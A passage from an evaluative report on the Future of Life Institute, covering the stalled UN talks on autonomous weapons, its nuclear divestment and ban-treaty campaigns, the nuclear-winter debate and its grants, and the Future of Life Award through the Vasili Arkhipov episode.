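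Terrorists have not managed anything on that scale. Islamic State's early drones caused alarm but little serious damage. More extremists are trying, however. In *The ungoverned sky*, Paterson and Khalil (2026) found that violent plots involving drones had risen sharply in five years and that domestic defences were badly matched to the threat. They recommended layered defences, much as Scharre had. In *How to Protect the United States Against Drones* (2026), published in May, two strategists from an American military counter-drone task force were still urging the government to connect its defences under a common command. The layers Scharre had in mind were still incomplete even in the United States more than eight years after his article.

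The evidence on tracing attackers is mixed. Ukraine claimed responsibility for its raid on the air bases almost immediately. But when drone sightings closed Copenhagen's airport for several hours in September 2025, the Danish police could not say at the time who was responsible.

The war in Ukraine also complicates the moral argument for human control. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone operators had deliberately hunted civilians around Kherson, killing almost 150 people. The operators could see their victims on a screen. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have protected those victims, but weapons that needed no operators could let an army hunt many more civilians.

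## What came of the campaign at the United Nations?

FLI and its allies wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026 but did not get one. In November 2026, after more than a decade of talks in Geneva, governments agreed to spend two more years working on an instrument that may not be binding. The campaign did win large majorities in the UN General Assembly. FLI contributed publicity and scientific authority, but other organisations started the diplomatic campaign and shaped most of its proposals.

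### How the Geneva talks work

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states. Governments adopted it in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. Separate protocols set detailed rules for particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, and campaigners wanted a new one for autonomous weapons.

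Members start by giving a group of governmental experts a mandate, which sets out what the group may work on and for how long. Any member can take part, and the group has usually met for about ten days a year. It reports to the members' annual meeting or to a review conference, held roughly every five years. The members can then renew the mandate, let it lapse, or agree to negotiate a protocol. A protocol would bind only the countries that chose to join it.

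All these decisions require consensus, so one country can stop the process by objecting, even over a matter unrelated to weapons. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers, and members had to hold their whole annual meeting informally, according to *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024). Reaching Critical Will reported that the next annual meeting lasted 31 minutes.

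The CCW last banned a type of weapon in 1995, when it outlawed blinding lasers. The argument for consensus is that a treaty on autonomous weapons would achieve less if the countries building them stayed out.

### From 2014 to the failure of 2021

CCW members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They set up the formal expert group in 2016. It first met in November 2017, when FLI screened *Slaughterbots* for delegates.

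In 2019 members endorsed eleven guiding principles. These affirm that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and that accountability for their use stays with people and cannot be transferred to machines. The principles created no new legal duties and do not require a person to control each attack. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* blames much of the weakness of the expert group's work on the two countries' objections to references to human control.

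The International Committee of the Red Cross and several campaign groups hoped the December 2021 review conference would open treaty negotiations. The Japan Times (2021) named Japan and the United States among the countries that blocked negotiations. Members instead gave the experts another year, with a mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (reprinted in United Nations, 2022).

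A three-year mandate followed in 2023. Under it, the experts were to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). They could write down what an agreement might contain, but not decide whether it would be a treaty. Stop Killer Robots complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* that this was far from negotiating. The mandate allowed ten days of meetings a year, or 30 in total before the next review conference.

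### The two-tier proposal

Most supporters of a treaty want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. An influential 2021 proposal from the International Committee of the Red Cross would ban weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control, and weapons that target people. A guide for diplomats by the Future of Life Institute (2024) describes much the same plan, with limits on where and for how long an army could use the weapons that remained legal.

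The drone in *Slaughterbots* would be illegal because it targets people. A weapon that kept learning after launch would also be illegal if its operator could no longer foresee what it would attack. Ships could keep their guns for shooting down missiles. Armies could probably keep the Harpy, which dives at radars, but might have to limit how long and over what area it circled so that the operator could check for civilians nearby.

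The two-tier proposal is narrower than FLI's 2018 pledge, which rejects any machine decision to take a human life. It could allow a missile that picks out a tank by itself, because the target is a vehicle, even though the strike will kill the crew. This makes the proposal easier for armies to accept, but it also makes civilians' safety depend heavily on whether the software can tell an army lorry from a civilian one.

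### Who supports a treaty, and who doesn't

Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments' positions for the Stop Killer Robots campaign, counts 130 states in favour of a binding agreement. By September 2026, 76 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, and 70 of them belonged to the CCW, a majority of its members.

The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. The supporters' main legal argument is that an attacker who can't foresee a weapon's target may be unable to make those judgements. Supporters also worry about who would be accountable for a mistake.

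Opponents reply that those laws already cover every weapon. The United States and Britain have preferred voluntary limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*, a 2023 American declaration affirmed that autonomous weapons have legitimate uses if armies follow the law and keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command. Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, but it leaves each army to decide how much human control is enough, which a treaty would be meant to settle.

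Computer Weekly reported that Britain has also resisted a working definition, which its government called "a gift to our adversaries". China says it would support a binding agreement when conditions are ripe. In Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this deliberate ambiguity.

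Accounts of France's and Germany's positions conflict. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* lists them among the countries that considered the draft ready for negotiation in 2025. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's coverage, lists them among those that opposed a binding law in November 2026. Both could be right, because a country can be willing to negotiate on a text while hoping the result will be voluntary.

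### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single country can block a resolution there. Its members vote in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then again in a plenary session. The table shows the votes for, against and abstaining, in that order, on the main resolutions about autonomous weapons.

| Year | First Committee | Plenary | Voted against in committee |
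|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | Expected in December | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

About the same number of states have supported each resolution, but the texts have become stronger. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General for a report, and the 2024 resolution arranged consultations in New York. In 2025 the Assembly called on the Geneva experts to finish their draft with a view to negotiations. The October 2026 resolution urged states to negotiate rules.

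The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the next two. None of them is legally binding, so opponents could lose the votes in New York by wide margins and still block a treaty at the talks in Geneva.

### The 2026 review conference

Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the CCW's 128 members agreed on the experts' final text in early September 2026. The agreement covered the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, which governments had disputed for years. An earlier draft, the United Nations' *Rolling text* (2025), described one as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention.

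Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that Russia and the United States had insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version no longer mentioned ethics, or the design and development of weapons. It also dropped predictability, the basis of one of the two bans the ICRC wants.

Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed that the review conference start treaty negotiations. The United States had suggested a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, according to Excélsior.

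The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened. A clear majority had backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. During the last night, supporters gave up the word "protocol" and offered "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still said that states would negotiate an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

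Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both the United States and Russia. But diplomats quoted by Antena 3 said the Americans had looked for a compromise while Russia deliberately obstructed the talks.

The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Tegmark complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that states had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year".

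Nakamitsu has a point, because the 2023 mandate covered only the elements of an instrument, and the new one covers the instrument itself. But the experts must still work by consensus, so Russia or the United States can refuse a binding text in 2028, as they could in 2026.

The majority could instead negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Governments banned cluster munitions this way in 2008, and adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by a vote at a UN conference in 2017. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could be much stricter. But the countries that voted against the 2026 resolution would probably not join, and they include some of the most advanced developers of these weapons.

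### What FLI did, and what it can take credit for

FLI was one of several organisations pressing for a treaty, but not the main one. Stop Killer Robots began in 2013 and by 2025 was a coalition of more than 270 groups in 70 countries, according to Human Rights Watch (2025), one of its founders. The campaign tracks governments' positions and advises diplomats on tactics. The ICRC has a recognised role in promoting the laws of war, so governments treat it as a legal authority. It comments on drafts paragraph by paragraph. For example, in August 2026 it warned governments not to narrow the experts' definition (ICRC, 2026).

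FLI had the support of famous scientists, a popular film and, later, plenty of money. In August 2018 a speaker read a statement at a CCW meeting on behalf of the signatories of FLI's weapons letters. Two years later FLI launched a policy campaign on autonomous weapons. In its position paper, FLI, the organisation behind the Asilomar principles, acknowledges that ethical principles are a welcome first step but cannot govern AI adequately by themselves.

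In February 2024 FLI started a monthly newsletter and a database, Autonomous Weapons Watch. FLI says the database covers "the scariest autonomous weapons in production, and on today's market", so it is not a neutral survey. But it gives diplomats named products to discuss, which is useful because some governments have treated such weapons as hypothetical.

Tallinn gave the opening keynote at a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna that April, and Aguirre spoke on a panel. Computer Weekly reported that both thought the CCW was highly unlikely to produce binding measures. Aguirre wanted a treaty negotiated in the General Assembly. He argued that voluntary limits would not stop the weapons from spreading, and that a treaty would leave countries free to develop defences. The institute did not give up on the CCW, though. FLI says it joined six governments, the ICRC and others in co-sponsoring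 a New York forum that September on treaty negotiations in 2026. The November conference produced no binding measures, as Aguirre had thought likely.

CCW members had agreed to discuss autonomous weapons before FLI existed, so FLI did not put them on the UN's agenda. FLI also did not originate the main wording, "meaningful human control", which Article 36 was promoting in 2013, two years before FLI's first weapons letter used it. On its campaign page, FLI refers readers to the Red Cross for the two-tier position.

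There is also no public evidence that FLI changed any government's vote. The most important switch in the table was by the United States, which moved against FLI's position after Donald Trump returned to office.

FLI's best claim to influence is that it helped shift the argument from accidents to cheap weapons that could spread to terrorists. By November 2026 Stop Killer Robots was pointing out how cheaply manufacturers could produce autonomous weapons in large numbers, and the UN human rights office was warning that armed groups and criminals might get them. The letters and *Slaughterbots* probably helped make these worries familiar. But diplomats had also watched Russia and Ukraine build cheap drones by the million, and many would have reached the same conclusion without FLI.

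## What did the institute do about nuclear weapons?

FLI's nuclear work was concentrated in two periods. In 2016 and 2017 it campaigned first for its home city to stop investing in companies that make nuclear weapons, and then for a UN treaty banning the weapons. From 2022 it focused on the effects of nuclear war, with a research programme of at least $3 million and a video simulation. Much of this work relies on the theory of nuclear winter, in which soot from fires lit by nuclear strikes rises into the stratosphere and cools the planet. Scientists largely agree that enough soot in the stratosphere would cause severe cooling, but they disagree about how much would reach it.

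### The Cambridge pension fund

In January 2016 Tegmark and Lucas Perry, who worked on divestment for FLI, met Denise Simmons, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Tegmark and Perry had learned from public documents that the city had money in companies that help make nuclear weapons, including Honeywell. Simmons was keen to get rid of these investments, and she and FLI drafted a resolution for the city council.

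Perry (2016), in *Cambridge Divests $1 Billion From Nukes Following Grassroots Campaign*, writes that over the next two months FLI gave talks to residents' groups, recruited people to testify, and wrote a 207-page report on the city's holdings and on mutual funds the city could buy instead. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, supplied much of the data on nuclear weapons producers and their investors. King, in *Divesting From Nuclear Weapons*, credits a wider coalition, including Massachusetts Peace Action and students from four local universities.

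The council voted unanimously in favour on 21 March. FLI announced that Cambridge had divested $1 billion, which was an exaggeration. According to the text in FLI's *Hawking Says Don't Bank on the Bomb and Cambridge Votes to Divest* (2016), the councillors asked the city manager to work with the pension board "to ensure divestment" and report back to them. Perry himself wrote that they had recommended divestment. FLI published both accounts within three weeks of the vote, and neither reports that anybody had sold any shares. FLI's *U.S. Conference of Mayors Supports Cambridge Nuclear Divestment* reported that the US Conference of Mayors nevertheless commended Cambridge for "unanimously deciding" to divest.

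The $1 billion was also the size of the whole pension fund. Perry found that only 1.8% (nine) of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, were directly involved in making nuclear weapons. If the fund had spread its money evenly across the index, it would have had to sell about $18 million of shares. Perry was right that the small percentage made divestment easy, but it also meant that little money was at stake.

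Selling shares doesn't take money from Honeywell, because another investor buys them. The price might fall if many large investors sold at once, but a weapons maker's income comes from government contracts. Perry's better argument was about stigma. Investors had shunned the makers of landmines and cluster munitions, and he thought this had helped change government policy. One city cannot create a stigma alone, but more than 50 European institutions had already made similar decisions, and FLI hoped other American cities would follow.

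The councillors had also asked for a public forum on divestment. The City of Cambridge (2018) advertised one for that January, where Perry was to explain how people could move their own savings out of nuclear weapons.

### The scientists' letter and the ban treaty

In 2017 most of the world's governments were negotiating the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) at the UN. The Future of Life Institute says it mobilised 3,700 scientists in 100 countries, including 30 Nobel laureates, to support the treaty. It also showed a video at the UN during the talks. In their open letter, the scientists argued that their profession had a special responsibility because it had invented the weapons, and they named nuclear winter as the most horrible danger.

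Countries that join the treaty may not develop, test, make, own, transfer, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They may not let another country station such weapons on their territory, or help anyone do any of these things. A country with nuclear weapons can join if it destroys them first or agrees to destroy them by a deadline. Members must also help people in their territory harmed by nuclear explosions, and take steps to clean up contaminated land.

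On 7 July 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The treaty came into force in January 2021, and by the end of September 2025 it had 74 members, while another 25 countries had signed but not ratified it. None of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined, nor has any NATO member.

FLI deserves only a little of the credit for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The General Assembly had authorised the negotiations in December 2016, before the scientists' letter came out, and the final vote wasn't close. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, a coalition of several hundred groups, had been working towards a ban for years and won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for that work. The letter probably helped the treaty's supporters to show that scientists agreed with them.

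It is harder to tell whether the treaty matters. Most of its members had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and many belong to regional nuclear-free zones, so joining changed little for them. The United States, Britain and France said on the day of the vote that they never intended to join. They argued that the treaty did not address the threats that make nuclear deterrence necessary. Some critics add that a ban puts pressure mainly on democracies, because campaigners can't do much in Russia, China or North Korea.

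Supporters reply that stigma has to come before disarmament. A bank can more easily refuse to finance a weapon that 122 governments voted to outlaw, which makes the treaty useful to campaigns like the one in Cambridge. They also claim some credit for a November 2022 declaration by the G20 group of large economies, which called threats to use nuclear weapons "inadmissible". But Russia's months of such threats over Ukraine explain the declaration at least as well. No country has given up a warhead because of the treaty. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Arms Control Today), finds that essentially all the nuclear-armed states are modernising or expanding their arsenals.

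Ross also notes that fear of a worldwide climate disaster was an important reason for the treaty. If nuclear winter is real, a country without nuclear weapons could lose its harvests to a war it took no part in, so it has a direct interest in other countries' arsenals.

### From a burning city to a failed harvest

Scientists began modelling nuclear winter in the early 1980s. Studies later that decade predicted less severe freezing than the most extreme earlier forecasts, but still predicted a catastrophe after a war between the superpowers. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, describes the process from the explosion to its effects on society.

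A nuclear explosion gives off a flash of heat that can ignite things kilometres away. The blast wave that follows blows out some of the flames but starts new fires and leaves smouldering rubble. If there is enough to burn and the weather is favourable, the separate fires can merge into a firestorm, a single huge fire with a powerful column of hot air rising from it.

The smoke contains soot, or black carbon, which strongly absorbs sunlight. How long the soot stays in the air depends on how high it rises. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain and snow usually remove it within days or weeks. In the stratosphere above, it can stay for years because there is almost no rain and the air gets warmer with height, which limits vertical mixing.

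Soot can also rise after sunlight heats it, because it warms the surrounding air, which carries it upward. Scientists have observed this in smoke from enormous forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20, which rose high into the stratosphere and remained there for months. But those fires put at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot into the smoke, whereas forecasts of nuclear winter involve millions of tonnes.

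Soot in the stratosphere spreads around the world and blocks sunlight. The land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly. Rainfall declines in many places, including regions that depend on the summer monsoon. Smoke and nitrogen oxides also destroy ozone, so more harmful ultraviolet radiation may reach the ground even though less sunlight does. Crops grow too slowly to ripen before the season ends, or the cold damages them.

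### How many people would starve?

The best-known estimate came out in August 2022. Its ten authors included Alan Robock of Rutgers University and Brian Toon of the University of Colorado, two leading researchers on nuclear winter. They fed the results of a climate model into a crop model and a fishery model, then calculated how much food each country would have in the second year after a war, after its stores had run out.

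The team examined six amounts of soot. The first five come from wars between India and Pakistan, and the last from a war between Russia and the United States and its allies. A weapon of 15 kilotons is about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Kilotons each | Killed directly | Change in world food calories | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
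| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | +14% | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | −6% | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | −17% | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | −28% | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | −37% | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | −77% | 5.3 billion |

In the worst case, temperatures over farmland fall by almost 15°C, and the main crops yield about 90% fewer calories three to four years after the war. Robock has since summarised the results in the Future of Life Institute's *Impacts of Nuclear War on Agriculture and Global Food Security* by saying that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. Even in the second case, over a billion people survive the famine, so the war might not be an existential catastrophe.

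In the first row, the world has more food because the calculation assumes that people eat half of the grain they now feed to animals. That more than replaces the lost harvest, though the main crops yield 7% less, a bigger fall than any since the UN's records began in 1961. Yet 255 million people go without food. The team also assumed that countries stop trading food, which in their model would have left about 5% of people, or 350 million, without enough to eat in 2010 even without a war. Most or all of the deaths in the first row therefore come from the end of trade and not from the cold.

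Trade and sharing matter in the larger regional wars too. The team found that at 47 million tonnes of soot there could still be enough food for everyone if people shared it equally across the world, wasted none and ate all the grain that now goes to livestock. Nobody expects that to happen during a global panic, so the forecast of 2.5 billion deaths in that row depends on assumptions about governments as much as about the weather. At 150 million tonnes, there would be too little food even if people shared it.

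The team left out some measures that would help, such as switching to hardier crops or growing seaweed and mushrooms. It also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination, and the effect of extra ultraviolet light on crops, all of which would make the famine worse. It optimistically assumed that the authorities in each country would distribute food to keep as many people alive as possible.

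The number of weapons is more doubtful. The researchers set the war in the fifth row in 2025 and assumed 500 weapons, but India and Pakistan had only about 350 warheads between them that year. The National Academies' scenario for a regional war uses 150 warheads, and their largest scenario uses 2,000, less than half the number in the last row. The committee thought countries would probably fire only about half of their warheads and keep the rest to deter others.

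### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

The famine team did not simulate burning cities. It took the amounts of soot from earlier work and placed them in the atmosphere. A rough formula shows what goes into such an amount:

soot in the stratosphere = number of fires × area of each × fuel per square metre × share of fuel that becomes soot × share of soot that rises high enough

Suppose 100 fires each burn 13 square kilometres, roughly the area that burned in Hiroshima. If each square metre holds 150 kilograms of fuel and 2% of it turns into soot, the fires produce 3.9 million tonnes of soot. With 15 kilograms of fuel per square metre, they produce a tenth as much. If only 5% of the 3.9 million tonnes rises high enough to affect the climate, that leaves about 200,000 tonnes. These numbers are only illustrative, but with differences this large, two teams could agree on how soot affects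 the climate and still reach very different conclusions about a war.

In 2018, Jon Reisner and eight colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, modelled the fires and climate effects of a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. When they put 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere, they got much the same cooling as Robock and Toon had. But when they simulated the fires, they found no nuclear winter, because the cities produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot and nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removed it.

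Robock, Toon and a colleague replied in 2019 that the Los Alamos team had based its fuel estimate on an American suburb, where houses stand far apart, while many districts in India and Pakistan are much denser. They also objected that the team had stopped the simulation before the fires burned out. The Los Alamos team answered that adding fuel did not change its main conclusion.

In 2020, scientists at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, got results between the two. In their simulations, soot from fires in dense fuel reached the stratosphere and cooled the planet for several years, while soot from fires in sparse fuel had little effect. This suggests that both sides could be right about different cities. It also makes fuel the most useful thing to measure, since researchers can survey how much of it existing cities contain.

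Ross sees the dispute as largely institutional. Scientists at universities and civilian laboratories have mostly expected severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have played it down. He argues that the weapons laboratories gain from a strategy that keeps a first strike as an option, and that nuclear winter would make a first strike suicidal even if the enemy never fired back. He also complains that the weapons laboratories don't collaborate with university researchers, who learn about the laboratories' work from conferences and publications.

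The conflict of interest is real, but it isn't evidence about how high smoke rises. The Livermore results also don't fit Ross's division neatly. Many of the university researchers want nuclear disarmament, so people could dismiss their work on the same grounds.

The National Academies' committee did no modelling of its own and largely declined to choose between the two sides. It considered the climate part of the calculation relatively solid and the fire part much less so, because modern cities contain different materials from those that burned in 1945, nobody has good maps of their fuel, and existing models simulate urban fires poorly. How people would choose targets and cope afterwards is also very uncertain. The errors accumulate from one step to the next, so the committee concluded that nobody can yet give precise consequences for any particular war.

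The National Academies committee recommended that several groups run different models on the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists routinely do. According to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee urged researchers to spend less time on extreme cases when it presented its findings. A UN scientific panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027. China was the only nuclear-armed country to vote for that assessment.

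None of this makes nuclear winter unlikely, and the committee accepted that a nuclear war would do severe environmental damage. But the estimate of 5 billion deaths comes from one climate model, one crop model and a war with 4,400 warheads, so it is a reasonable warning but not a reliable forecast.

### Paying for better answers

In August 2022, FLI gave its annual award to eight people, including Robock and Toon, for discovering or publicising nuclear winter. The next month it announced a grants programme on nuclear weapons, as part of the wider funding that a cryptocurrency gift had made possible. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI September 2022 Newsletter* (2022) promised at least $3 million and called for "new science and advocacy that can compel policymakers" to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

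The rules resembled those of the 2015 AI grants, and projects could again last up to three years. FLI published the winners in May 2023, and its *Nuclear War Research* page lists ten projects.

Robock received $500,000 to repeat his work on famine with several climate and crop models instead of one of each, and to add shortages of fuel and fertiliser. He also planned software that would let nuclear-armed governments estimate how many civilians their war plans would kill. According to the Future of Life Institute, Christian Folberth, at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, received $462,024 to run a large set of crop models at different levels of soot. He wanted to find out how much farmers could save by planting other crops or changing the growing season. Another team set out to improve three crop models that handle frost and waterlogged soil badly because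 scientists built them to study warming and drought.

Several projects dealt with the smoke. The Future of Life Institute's *Constraining Nuclear War Fire Emissions and their Impacts on the Climate System* describes a $450,000 grant to Francesco Pausata at the University of Quebec in Montreal. He pointed out that earlier studies had included only soot, although a forest fire can release ten times as much of other carbon particles. Toon planned to build a database of how much smoke different materials give off and to compare attacks on cities with attacks on military targets, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Studies of Environmental Impacts of Nuclear Conflicts* (2023). Another team proposed to simulate burning cities in detail, using data on real city layouts, and to calculate how high the smoke would rise. Los Alamos and the university scientists disagree about that height, so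 this may have been the most valuable project on the list.

Susan Solomon of MIT, who helped explain the Antarctic ozone hole, received $283,857. The Future of Life Institute's *Halogen-catalyzed reactions on smoke destroy the ozone layer after regional nuclear war* gives her reasoning. Burning plastics, insulation and flame retardants release chlorine and bromine, which destroy ozone, and earlier estimates had left them out. Another team studied what the extra ultraviolet light would do to crops and plankton.

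James Haywood of the University of Exeter received $272,000 for a project described in the Future of Life Institute's *StratospHeric aerosol Impacts under Various nuclEaR conflict scenarios (SHIVER)*. He planned to use a British climate model to check earlier results, and to simulate a war in eastern Europe with as few as ten Hiroshima-sized weapons. The last of the ten teams was writing software to help researchers build and share nuclear war scenarios.

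Most of these topics match gaps that the National Academies identified two years later. FLI had also invited proposals on the psychological effects of nuclear testing and on whether military planners consider humanitarian harm, but all ten winners work on physical or biological effects, or on tools for modelling a war.

There are still reasons to be careful with the results. FLI was paying for evidence about a cause it had already joined, and it gave grants to two scientists it had just honoured for their conclusions. The team improving the crop models promised "quantitative evidence for the catastrophic indirect but global effects of nuclear conflict" before it had done the work. Haywood's project is reassuring because an independent model could show that the earlier results were wrong.

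FLI's page on the programme describes the teams' plans but lists no resulting papers. A three-year project that began in mid-2023 would not have finished until 2026, and journals can take a year or more to publish. Folberth's institute has a project called ANFOS on food shortages after a nuclear war, which appears to be the one FLI funded. Ross mentioned it as a current effort in October 2025.

FLI's contribution will also be hard to separate from that of earlier donors. Open Philanthropy had already given Rutgers $2,982,206 for Robock and Toon to study the same sequence from targets to famine, and added about $3 million in 2020. But FLI brought in other teams, which matters more for settling the dispute than another grant to Robock and Toon would have.

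FLI's later work on nuclear weapons has been more about AI. In July 2023 it released *Artificial Escalation*, a short film in which the United States and China rush to build AI into the systems that control their nuclear weapons. In September 2024 it gave $1.5 million to the Federation of American Scientists for an 18-month project on AI and global risks, including nuclear deterrence, according to the federation's *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024).

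### The most realistic simulation?

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI August 2022 Newsletter* (2022) presented a video FLI had made of a nuclear war seen from space, along with the research behind it. In June 2023, FLI released a more ambitious video about a war between the United States and Russia. It follows the missiles to their targets, then shows smoke spreading around the Northern Hemisphere, temperatures falling and people starving. FLI calls it the world's most realistic simulation of such a war, based on real present-day targets and the latest science on nuclear winter.

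FLI's video of a nuclear war may well be the most realistic one that the public can watch, and the order of events is right, but some parts are more certain than others. Engineers know very well how long a missile takes to reach its target. The real war plans are secret, so the choice of targets is an informed guess. For the smoke and the famine, FLI relied on the university scientists' models, and the video doesn't mention that another group of scientists expects most of the soot to stay low enough for rain to remove it.

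FLI's own grants show how much was still unknown. When FLI published Toon's award, a month before the video came out, he still planned to finish a list of military targets in Russia and the NATO countries and work out how much smoke a global nuclear war would produce.

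## Who received the Future of Life Award, and did they avert catastrophe?

The Future of Life Award is FLI's prize for people who made the world much safer or better with little recognition at the time. FLI gave it to 24 people between 2017 and 2024. Two of them, William Foege and Viktor Zhdanov, certainly helped end smallpox, which had killed hundreds of millions. The first two winners, the Soviet officers Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, may each have prevented a nuclear war, but the evidence is weaker than FLI's announcements suggest.

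### The prize and its winners

Tallinn pays for the prize, which is $50,000 for each winner, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Future of Life Award* page. The total is $1.2 million if every winner received the full sum. When a winner has died, relatives collect the money.

Anyone can nominate a candidate. Nominators use the form on the Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award* search page to explain, in up to 2,000 words, how the candidate saved thousands or millions of lives, or made today "dramatically better", with evidence where possible. FLI chooses the winner and pays $3,000 to whoever nominated them.

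| Year | Winners | What FLI honoured them for |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Vasili Arkhipov | Averting nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis |
| 2018 | Stanislav Petrov | Overriding a false warning of an American missile attack |
| 2019 | Matthew Meselson | Campaigning for the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention |
| 2020 | William Foege, Viktor Zhdanov | Contributing to the eradication of smallpox |
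| 2021 | Joseph Farman, Susan Solomon, Stephen Andersen | Protecting the ozone layer |
| 2022 | Jeannie Peterson, Paul Crutzen, John Birks, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Carl Sagan, Georgiy Stenchikov, Alan Robock | Developing and popularising the science of nuclear winter |
| 2023 | Nicholas Meyer, Edward Hume, Brandon Stoddard, Walter Parkes, Lawrence Lasker | Reducing the risk of nuclear war through the films *The Day After* and *WarGames* |
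| 2024 | James Moor, Batya Friedman, Steve Omohundro | Laying the foundations of computer ethics and AI safety |

The Future of Life Institute's history page describes the award as annual, but in August 2026 its website listed no winner after 2024. FLI has also applied its criterion of little recognition loosely. Sagan was one of the most famous scientists in America when he warned about nuclear winter, and about 100 million people watched *The Day After* on its first broadcast.

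### What happened on submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left the Arctic coast for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. Arkhipov was the brigade's chief of staff and sailed on B-59, under Captain Valentin Savitsky. President Kennedy announced a blockade of Cuba on 22 October. The next day Moscow ordered the submarines to take up positions in the Atlantic, and they arrived on the 24th.

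In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, a talk he gave in Moscow in 1997, Arkhipov said that most compartments were about 50°C, the hottest reached up to 65°C, and sailors fainted. Contact with headquarters was unreliable, so the officers followed the crisis through snatches of American radio broadcasts.

On 27 October American ships found B-59 and dropped practice depth charges, small explosives meant as a signal to surface. Burr and Blanton (2002) point out in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the US Navy had no idea the submarine it was chasing had a nuclear weapon. That evening B-59 surfaced with its batteries exhausted, surrounded by an aircraft carrier and nine destroyers. Planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, shone searchlights into the officers' eyes and fired cannon past the boat.

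The witnesses disagree about when Savitsky nearly used the torpedo. Vadim Orlov, who ran B-59's radio intercept unit, said this happened before the submarine surfaced. In his account, which Mozgovoi (2002) published in a book on the four submarines, Savitsky ordered the torpedo made ready and shouted, "We will die, but we will sink them all". He then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

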